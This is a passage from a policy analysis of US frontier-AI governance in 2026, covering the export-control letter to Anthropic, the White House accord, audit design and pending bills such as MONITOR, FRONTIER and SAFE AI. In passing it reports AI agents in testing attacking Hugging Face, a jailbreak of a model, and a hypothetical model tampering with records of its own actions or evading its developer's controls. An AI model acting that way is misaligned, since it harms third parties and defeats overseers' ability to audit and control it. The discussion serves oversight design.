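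Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called it "voluntary in form" but thought it had mandatory implications. TechTarget questioned whether companies that sell to federal agencies, or hope to, would be free to refuse. The government can also hurt a developer by refusing to buy its products. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reported that a divided federal appeals court found the Pentagon justified in excluding Anthropic's models from its supply chain on national security grounds.

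### The export-control letter

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power, export controls. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic about its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic had blocked from cybersecurity tasks. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Lutnick barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum that Sanders and Casar propose in their bill.

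The ban covered foreigners everywhere, including those Anthropic employed in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody.

Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a program and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official instead blamed the company's unwillingness to address the government's concerns. The dispute is hard for outsiders to judge because Anthropic says the government had given it only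 verbal evidence.

Lutnick cited two legal powers. One lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching foreign military intelligence. The law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, described the department's use of these powers as novel. An earlier rule had covered a model's weights but not the model itself. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had also said that using software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators think it currently lacks that power.

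No court has settled the question. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reported that Legion, a legal-software company with developers in Canada, sued because it had lost access to the model central to its work. Legion dropped the case after the department lifted the controls (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). A future challenge would also be difficult, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual rules for challenging federal agencies in court.

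On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for and deal with security problems. According to Fortune, Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

Export controls are poorly suited to preventing superintelligence, although they can take a model off the market in an evening. They are meant to keep dangerous tools away from foreign powers, so they do little to restrict a company whose staff and customers are all American. A system that escaped human control would be just as dangerous if only Americans had built and used it.

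### Does the government already approve releases?

For a few weeks in June, Anthropic could give Mythos 5 only to organisations that the Commerce Department had cleared. Mayer Brown also described a second developer, which released new models on 26 June to a small group of partners first because the government had asked it to. That company called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a "repeatable process for future model releases".

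There is less public evidence of a standing approval system. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, from earlier in 2026, reported that the government was finally regulating the deployment of models, but added "sort of". That still seems fair. The order disclaims any power to approve models, and the June letter applied to one company. But other developers saw what happened to Anthropic and might now be more reluctant to refuse a request.

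Anthropic had worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but still received the letter. A licensing system would at least have given the company a decision it could rely on or appeal. In its statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should happen through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

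### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

After the Hugging Face attack, the administration turned to voluntary commitments from AI companies. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point safety plan. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors", who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. They also promised to work to prevent their tools from hacking into systems or entering them "in unintended ways". Mascellino's (2026) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* adds that the accord covers oversight by company boards.

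This promise comes closer than the June order to addressing the problem that the July attack exposed, because it covers how models behave and isn't tied to a release date. But it is only a promise, which Trump called "morally binding," and developers outside the six have not made it.

A company that broke its pledge might still face action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against businesses that deceive consumers and has often done so when firms ignored their own privacy policies. The FTC would have to show that the pledge was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them. That is harder to show for a pledge made to the president than for a privacy policy that customers accept when they sign up.

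On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, named after the term he now prefers for all AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the FTC's chairman, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. AFP's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026) noted that Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and has no background in technology. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing in the documents released by then that gave the group a role in enforcing the accord.

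The Force has 120 days to review the risks and existing law and to recommend what the government should do. If the period began with Trump's announcement, it ends on 1 February 2027. At its first meeting in October, the Force asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biological risks, and "model control and accountability", according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

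On 3 December the Force and the six companies agreed on deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, according to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 January the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim" to have an independent board committee review whether they are keeping to the accord. They will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). The deadlines did not change the accord's legal status, and Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), still called it "nonbinding".

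The companies must hire auditors by a December deadline, a month before they have to settle the minimum standards, so an auditor may start work without knowing what to check. A company could also meet the December deadline before any of its models has been audited.

| Instrument | What a company must do | Who checks | If it refuses | Basis of the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing; it may offer a model for review up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | The NSA decides which models qualify | No penalty in the order | Persuasion |
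| Export-control letter | Get a licence before giving foreign nationals access | Commerce Department | Civil and criminal penalties | Statute, on a reading no court has tested |
| Federal purchasing | Satisfy the agency that is buying | The agency, such as the Pentagon | It loses the business | Contract, backed by procurement law |
| White House accord | Set up internal controls, hire an auditor and have its board review compliance | The auditor and the company's board | No stated penalty | Persuasion, with a possible FTC case for deception |
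| Super Intelligence Force | Nothing that the Force can compel by itself | Clayton and three other officials | No stated penalty | Persuasion, though its members' own agencies have statutory powers |

### How an audit would work

Under the December commitments, each of the six companies hires its auditor, and presumably chooses and pays the firm too. An auditor that wants its contract renewed then has a reason to avoid reporting problems.

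A field experiment in India suggests how serious this can be. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) studied factories in Gujarat that hired private firms to measure their pollution. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories reduced pollution. Pollution is much easier to measure than a model's behaviour is to judge, so an AI auditor who misreported results would be harder to catch. The six companies could copy the Gujarat scheme by paying into a shared fund and letting someone else assign the auditors, though an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum would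 be a poor choice to assign them.

The auditor next needs access to the model and the developer's records. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell, Siegmann and colleagues, 2024) argues that an auditor who can only query a model and read its answers will miss problems that the weights or training records could reveal. To investigate something like the July attack, an auditor would also need transcripts of the developer's internal tests.

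The number of transcripts matters as well. Suppose the model tampers with records of its own actions in one test run out of every 1,000. If the auditor reads 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts, the chance of seeing no tampering at all is:

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

To get that chance below 5%, the auditor would have to read about 3,000 transcripts. The outside investigators of the July attack had more than a thousand, which was enough because hundreds of agents had taken part and their messages were easy to find. Rare behaviour would be much easier to miss, and the calculation doesn't work if the company picks the transcripts.

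The published commitments require companies to hire auditors but don't settle what the public or the government will see, even if an auditor finds tampering ten days before a launch. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Kupor suggested in an interview that auditors could report to company boards while the government keeps the ability to verify compliance and take enforcement action. "We're not just going to sit around and wait," he said, for companies to report that they have done their work. In the two most informative outside reviews of 2026, of OpenAI's July attack and of Anthropic's research, the developer could remove confidential material before publication.

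The board could delay the launch, but it would weigh the auditor's warning against the disadvantage of letting a rival launch first. Some boards also have little independence. Mark Zuckerberg, for instance, controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he could replace directors who opposed him.

The auditor could not stop the release. If the board went ahead, the auditor could resign, and could do so publicly if the contract allowed it. The government could send another export-control letter, but only if somebody told it about the problem in time. It would again have to treat a safety problem as an export issue.

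Clayton knows a stronger system from his time at the SEC. American law requires listed companies to publish audited accounts. After the 2001 collapse of Enron, whose well-paid auditor had approved misleading accounts, Congress put independent directors in charge of hiring auditors and created a public body to inspect them. A company that can't get its accounts approved will struggle to keep its shares listed. AI auditing so far has no equivalent rules, and the signatories themselves stressed in December that standards for it still need to be developed.

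### Trump's case and the critics' case

Trump wants AI companies to police themselves while they grow as fast as possible. He argues a slowdown could give Chinese firms an advantage, and supports a rapid expansion of data centres. He has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax". His officials make a more careful case. Clayton accepts that AI can do harm but thinks consumer-protection and product-liability law can deal with much of it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Kupor argues that if the United States slowed down, its adversaries would carry on.

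This argument has some merit, because developers know far more about their models than any official does, and the classified review process may not keep up with new releases. The argument about China is also a serious objection to a long American pause, but it is much weaker against compulsory audits, because an audit need not take long. In his own order, Trump already asks companies to accept up to a month of government testing.

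Critics reply that companies have too much at stake to judge themselves. Senator Elizabeth Warren made this argument about Nvidia, one of the accord's signatories, after senators questioned its chief executive about whether the Chinese government could have obtained advanced chips. "He cannot be trusted," she said in a statement that AP quoted. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette, because the companies themselves admit that success could kill vast numbers of people.

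Even an honest company can notice its failures too late. OpenAI published a frank account of the July attack and let outsiders investigate, which counts in favour of self-policing, but it had also missed the early warnings. Product-liability law also tends to act too late, because it mainly compensates people after the harm. Compensation may be enough for a hacked website, but it would be useless if people permanently lost control of an AI system.

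Clayton has compared the administration's approach to early aviation, when the government promoted flying and safety together. The comparison supports his critics at least as well, because federal regulators can ground an aircraft and an airline can't decline an inspection. In June, the administration itself went beyond self-policing when it forced a model off the market over a flaw that its developer considered minor.

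Clayton's position may be changing. In October he said that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", and that a developer is responsible if its product hacks a website, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He was responding partly to news that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests between May and August. The Force is now considering mandatory incident reports, but it cannot require them on its own authority. Unless an existing statute gives one of its members' agencies that power, Clayton would have to ask Congress for the kind of law that Trump has ruled out.

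## Licensing and testing by a United States regulator

Several members of Congress have drafted such laws anyway. Most of their proposals would let companies keep building advanced AI under a federal regulator with the power to stop a dangerous model.

Three of the proposals took their present form within about two weeks. On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published changes to the FRONTIER Act, which she and the Republican Jay Obernolte had introduced in July. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of their SAFE AI Act, and a discussion draft followed in early December. (Senator Mark Warner has a different proposal with the same name.) Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). All three would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department (Hashim,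 Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have the Energy Department test models instead.

Schiff argues that oversight should be compulsory because competition makes voluntary promises hard to sustain. A company that takes more care than its rivals risks falling behind them, he said in October, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A month earlier, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of putting independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that only a law could make every company accept them.

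### One model under the MONITOR Act

Suppose an American company has finished training a successor to GPT-6 Astra and wants to sell it. Today federal testing before release is voluntary.

Under the MONITOR Act, a company would have to submit its model to the new regulator and get approval before releasing it. An independent verification organisation, rather than government staff, would evaluate the model. If the regulator then refused the release, the company would have to keep the model off the market, presumably until it had fixed the problem.

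Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. It would still make a large difference to a company like Anthropic, which had to negotiate when Lutnick restricted its models in June because there was no published standard to meet.

If a company needs a regulator's approval to release a model, a slow review keeps the model off the market. OpenAI has instead proposed that Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) be required to evaluate every frontier model before release, but without the power to block one. A developer could go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that such a rule binds companies only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up.

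A simple formula shows how much work that might be:

models under review at any time = models arriving per year × length of a review in years

If developers submitted 60 models and major updates a year and each review took 30 days, about five would be under review at any time (60 × 30/365). If each review took 90 days, about 15 would be. With ten specialists on each review, the country would need 50 specialists in the first case and 150 in the second. Under MONITOR, most of them would work for the verification organisations, but the regulator would still need enough specialists of its own to tell a good evaluation from a bad one.

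A licence to release a model also comes too late to prevent some dangers. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. The company in this example could use its new model internally while it waited for approval, and one obvious use would be designing the next model.

Developers often update their models and the software around them, so the regulator would also have to decide which updates need fresh approval. Reviewing every update would soon create an unmanageable queue, but without any further review a company could get approval for a modest version and then improve it.

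### How the other bills differ

| | SAFE AI draft | FRONTIER Act | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Energy Department |
| Status in early December 2026 | Discussion draft | July version in a House committee; Trahan is revising it | In the Senate Commerce Committee |
| Coverage | Frontier models, including those a company uses only internally | Developers training models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for larger ones | Developers training models above 10^26 operations |
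| Testing | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | An Energy Department programme, before release |
| Power to block | Commerce secretary can block a release and issue emergency halts | Emergency orders against an "imminent catastrophic risk" | No release unless the developer takes part in testing |
| Penalties | Civil penalties, and liability for unintended acts against third parties | In the July version, up to $10 million per violation per day, and criminal liability for wilful violations | At least $1 million a day |
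| State laws | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive in the revision; the July version overrode many of them | Not overridden |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI draft the strongest of the three Commerce bills. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and federal evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone used them, even internally. Developers would also be liable for unintended acts by their models. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI under that rule after an attack like July's, and might not need to prove carelessness.

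The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve or the resources that go into them increase. CAISI could require a set level of human oversight too, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. CAISI could set a limit in advance and check whether a company had kept to it, without having to prove, as a British prosecutor would, that the company had pursued a forbidden aim.

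Limits on resources would be easier to enforce than limits on ability, because ability tests must be repeated many times to detect even a fairly large improvement. Suppose CAISI allowed each developer to at most double the computation in its largest training run each year. After two years the largest run could be 4 times its original size, compared with 16 to 25 times at the four-to-fivefold yearly growth that Sevilla and Roldán measured. Better algorithms would partly offset the restriction, so CAISI would have to keep adjusting the limit.

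The draft's main weakness is that most of its rules would start only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If Trump signed the bill in July 2027, those rules would take effect in January 2029, the month his term ends. Until then, the law would depend on emergency orders from a secretary he had chosen.

The FRONTIER Act does more to inform the government than to set limits, and it has no binding federal safety standards. Developers would publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks and submit to outside review. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, they would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and the larger ones would appear in a public register. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether the verification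 organisations remained independent of the companies they check. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan's revision would add disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement.

The commerce secretary could still stop a model in an emergency. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an order could cover developing a model or using it internally, as well as releasing it. The developer could then ask for a fast administrative hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could challenge the result in federal court in Washington.

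In the July version, this was also the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The clause would give developers some protection against another export-control letter like the one in June. But if a real danger arose and the secretary refused to act, no other official could step in on those grounds.

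Anthropic has circulated a draft that is more favorable to developers. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays reporting by Politico, describes a rule under which the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before halting a model. The danger would have to be imminent, come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, and threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Requiring a judge's approval is a good safeguard against a vindictive or badly informed official, but the model could keep running while government lawyers prepared their case. Under FRONTIER, the model would have to stop before the case was argued.

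Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has the strictest testing rule. A developer could not release a model without joining the Energy Department's programme and giving the department whatever it asked for, including the code, training data and weights. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a company that cooperated fully could apparently release a model that had done alarmingly badly in the tests. The bill is better understood as a way to gather evidence for a later law, because the department would have to give Congress a plan for permanent oversight within about a year.

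Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, are sponsoring a narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). It would require companies to keep the ability to slow or shut down their systems, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so after certain catastrophic incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. The bill covers a system only if its training cost more than $100 million in computing and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, the revenue requirement exempts every newly released model, because it earned nothing the year before. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but it would not have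 applied to that attack because it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others.

### Which body should hold the power

A regulator in the Commerce Department would probably grow out of CAISI, which already evaluates AI models. CAISI began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in 2025. Congress has never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, so a commerce secretary could presumably reorganise it again without congressional approval.

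CAISI is also very small. The spending package for fiscal 2026, which ended in September, allowed it up to $10 million (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Reliable staff figures are harder to find, but at a full cost of $250,000 a person, that sum would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees fewer than 100 power reactors along with other uses of nuclear material, had about 2,900 staff and a budget of more than $900 million in 2024. Trahan and Obernolte's June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, though Congress would still have had to appropriate the money.

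A regulator's funding problems are easier to fix than conflicts between its duties. The Atomic Energy Commission had to promote civilian nuclear power and also protect the public from it. By the early 1970s, critics thought it was putting promotion ahead of safety. At hearings that began in 1972, some of its own experts testified that they doubted reactors' emergency cooling systems would work as the commission claimed. Congress voted to abolish the commission in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, and a separate agency took over research and development until the new Energy Department assumed that work in 1977.

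Hawley and Blumenthal would therefore put the department that inherited the commission's promotional work in charge of testing AI. The department now promotes AI as well. It runs the Genesis Mission, a programme that uses AI to speed up science and involves several of the leading developers, and it has offered federal land for data centres.

The department is the strongest candidate on weapons expertise and access to secrets. Its national laboratories design nuclear weapons, run some of the world's fastest supercomputers and employ scientists with high security clearances. Almost nobody outside government can legally judge whether a model has revealed part of a bomb design. Anthropic has worked with the department's nuclear security agency on this problem since 2024. But the laboratories could do this work for another regulator, which would then decide whether a model could be released.

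Commerce has a conflict too, because much of its job is to help American companies sell their products. For example, Lau and colleagues report that the department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May, including buyers now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions, but they haven't shown that this happened. All three Commerce bills would let his department block a model, and he answers to a president who opposes binding rules.

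The Commerce Department can act quickly, as its June letter to Anthropic showed. Putting a regulator there has also had support for some time. An earlier U.S. Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, would have created an AI safety review office in the department.

An independent commission would have no duty to promote the industry. Its members would serve fixed terms, usually with a limit on how many could come from one party, so a president couldn't simply order them to approve a model. But that protection has weakened. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, before his term ended, and recent Supreme Court decisions have made such dismissals easier.

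Separating the regulator from the promoter didn't guarantee safety in the nuclear industry. The Three Mile Island reactor partly melted down in 1979, four years after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened as a separate regulator. A presidential commission investigated, found serious faults in the NRC, and recommended replacing its five members with a single administrator. Congress kept the five, but a reorganisation in 1980 let the chairman act alone in an emergency. The chairman of an AI commission would need a similar power, because a vote among five people could take longer than the agents took to get into Hugging Face.

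Critics of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also say it is too cautious. After 1978, it did not authorise construction of another power reactor until 2012. High costs and weak demand explain much of that gap, but an AI regulator could also become so cautious that it blocked useful models for years.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes Representative Jayapal's proposal for a separate body of this kind. It would license AI companies and be funded by their fees, which would protect it from annual budget fights. But Congress would have to approve any company worth $1 billion or more. Every leading developer is worth far more than that, so politicians would make the most important technical decisions. The new department in the Sanders-Casar bill would avoid that problem, although its head would presumably answer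 to the president.

Whichever body gets the power will have to rely on others for much of the testing, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of doing so. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' own employees do many of its checks. An FAA office of roughly 45 staff supervised about 1,500 Boeing employees in that scheme. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down automatically based on a single sensor's reading. In 2018 and 2019, faulty readings triggered the software on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

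During development, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and he judged the result catastrophic. A House committee found in 2020 that several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this but none of them told the agency. Boeing also made the software more powerful during development. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that a safety analysis given to the FAA listed 0.6 degrees as the furthest the software could move part of the tail, but on the finished aircraft it could move it 2.5 degrees. An AI company could make the same mistake by sending the regulator tests of an early version and then releasing a more capable one.

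The verification organisations in MONITOR and FRONTIER would not be the developers' own employees, but if developers chose and paid them, they would face the same pressure as the pollution auditors in Gujarat. Anthropic's draft expressly lets developers pay their evaluators, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That condition offers limited protection, because a developer can pay in full for an unfavourable report and hire a different evaluator the next year.

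The SAFE AI draft avoids this by using government evaluators. The NRC has similarly stationed inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, and it moves them after some years so they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. The SAFE AI evaluators would need a similar rule, and perhaps a ban on joining the developer soon afterwards, because AI companies pay several times a federal salary.

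A commission looks like the best body to hold the power permanently, if its chair can act alone in an emergency and the Energy Department's laboratories do its classified testing. But it would take the longest to set up. Congress could start with the Commerce Department, giving it the emergency powers and a much larger CAISI, and set a date for moving both to a commission. Commerce might not let them go, because departments rarely give up powers voluntarily.

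### What the states can already enforce

California is the only one of the three leading states whose frontier AI law is fully in force. Its attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, such as failing to publish its safety framework or failing to follow it. Developers have 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.

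New York can enforce its RAISE Act from 1 January, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, as the lawyer Jonathan Tam noted in *United States*. The New York law lacks the whistleblower protection that most similar schemes include, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Neither California nor New York can use its AI law to keep a dangerous model off the market.

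The states also define a reportable incident narrowly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explained that most of their categories require actual harm, such as death or injury. The states also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The July attack hurt nobody, so OpenAI could have argued that only the deception category might apply. Three of FRONTIER's four kinds of critical incident require no harm.

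Many developers would prefer one federal rulebook to 50 state ones. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly from extra tax revenue due to faster adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The group also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Complying with that many laws is a burden for a small company, but the frontier safety laws apply to very few developers, and those developers can afford the legal costs.

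Congress has moved away from the industry's position on overriding state AI laws. The July version of FRONTIER would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). A draft by Senate negotiators in September would also have overridden state AI laws, in return for a federal power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By December, all three Commerce bills left stronger state laws in place. Jacobs called her proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

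### The votes in the new Congress

In the Congress that sits from 3 January, Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, counting the independents who vote with them, and Republicans will have 44. In the House, Democrats will have at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173, a count that leaves out three seats. Their majority is enough to pass a bill in the House, but a minority in the Senate can filibuster most bills unless 60 senators vote to end debate. If Trump vetoed the bill, both chambers would need a two-thirds majority to override him.

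| Vote | Needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed if every Democrat votes yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | At least 259 | 28 to 31 |

The table assumes that everyone votes. The override majorities are two-thirds of the members who take part, so absences would lower them a little.

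Finding four Republican senators looks possible. Hawley already has his own bill, and Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks a strong AI bill could probably get 60 votes. Overriding a veto is much harder, because it needs a quarter of the Republicans in the Senate and about a sixth of those in the House. The bills have far less Republican support than that. The SAFE AI draft has one Republican sponsor. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced FRONTIER, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), but Obernolte has not signed on to Trahan's revision. Congress overrode only one of the ten vetoes Trump issued in his first term.

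Democrats could also slow themselves down. The June draft behind FRONTIER covered so many subjects that as many as eight House committees could have claimed jurisdiction, so its sponsors split it into 11 bills. Some House Democrats want a special panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their jurisdiction. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell of Washington is in line to chair the Commerce Committee again. Her framework, described in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, write safety standards, and would require independent audits before release. Her approach is closer to the three Commerce bills than to Hawley and Blumenthal's.

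The more promising route is to attach part of a bill to something the president can't easily veto, such as the annual defence bill or the laws that fund the government. Congress tightened the FAA's rules on delegation this way in December 2020, in a spending package that Trump signed 21 months after the second 737 MAX crash. For AI, Wiblin suggests starting with money for CAISI. He also sees signs of very broad support for compulsory incident reports, whistleblower protection and kill switches, but not yet for rules strong enough to slow the race between companies.

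## A ban and a pause enforced by a new United States department

Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would stop that race by permanently banning superintelligence and temporarily pausing other advanced AI. A person could reasonably support one measure without the other. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce both. The bill would also prohibit systems with certain "precursor" abilities, such as hacking, however little computation was used to build those systems.

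| | Ban | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Superintelligence | Systems trained with 10^25 operations or more |
| When it ends | Only if Congress repeals it | When the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules |
| What the department does | Supervises the destruction of any banned system | Writes the rules, then charters companies and approves models |
| Maximum penalties | 20 years in prison; forced dissolution of a company | The same |

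### From the pause to an approved model

Suppose an American company is halfway through training a successor to GPT-6 Astra when the bill becomes law. The pause would start at once, according to Stan, so the company would have to stop and store the unfinished model while the government set up a cabinet department.

An AI department would probably take longer to open than the Energy Department or Homeland Security did. Energy opened within two months of President Carter signing its law in August 1977, and Homeland Security opened two months after President Bush signed its law in November 2002. But both took over existing agencies (22 for Homeland Security), and an AI department would have little to take over except CAISI. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, created after the 2008 financial crisis, is probably a better guide. It opened a year after President Obama signed the law, and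 the Senate took two more years to confirm a director because Republicans objected to the bureau's design. A House bill from June 2026 would also create an AI department, but it is still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9323 (119th) Legislative Design*.

A board of AI experts would give the department what Sanders and Casar describe as independent advice, but the secretary could ignore the advice or replace the board's members. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccines. Congress could give the AI board more influence by modeling it on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which publishes recommendations about nuclear weapons plants. The energy secretary must say publicly whether he accepts them.

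The department would then write its rules. Federal agencies normally publish a draft, invite comments and respond to them before a rule takes effect. The Government Accountability Office examined 16 federal rules in 2009 and found that they had taken about four years on average. Congress could shorten this by letting the department issue interim rules first.

Under the rules, the company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before public release, Roll Call reported. The department could object to the plan before the company had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training. The MONITOR Act's approval before release would come after that money was spent. Similarly, a company planning a drug trial sends its plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may begin after 30 days unless the agency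 objects. An AI department would need the same power to block a plan, because a company that only had to file one could go ahead regardless.

The company could still finish training the model and use it for its own research while waiting for approval to release it. This gap would be smaller than in a system that only licenses releases, because the department would monitor models at every stage and the precursor ban would cover internal use of the most dangerous ones.

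Developers would also keep buying chips during the pause. When it ended, several might submit plans for training runs far larger than any before, and the first models trained under the new rules could be a bigger jump in capability than the last ones trained before the pause. The department could reduce this risk by approving large runs in steps, with tests after each step.

### If nobody staffs the department

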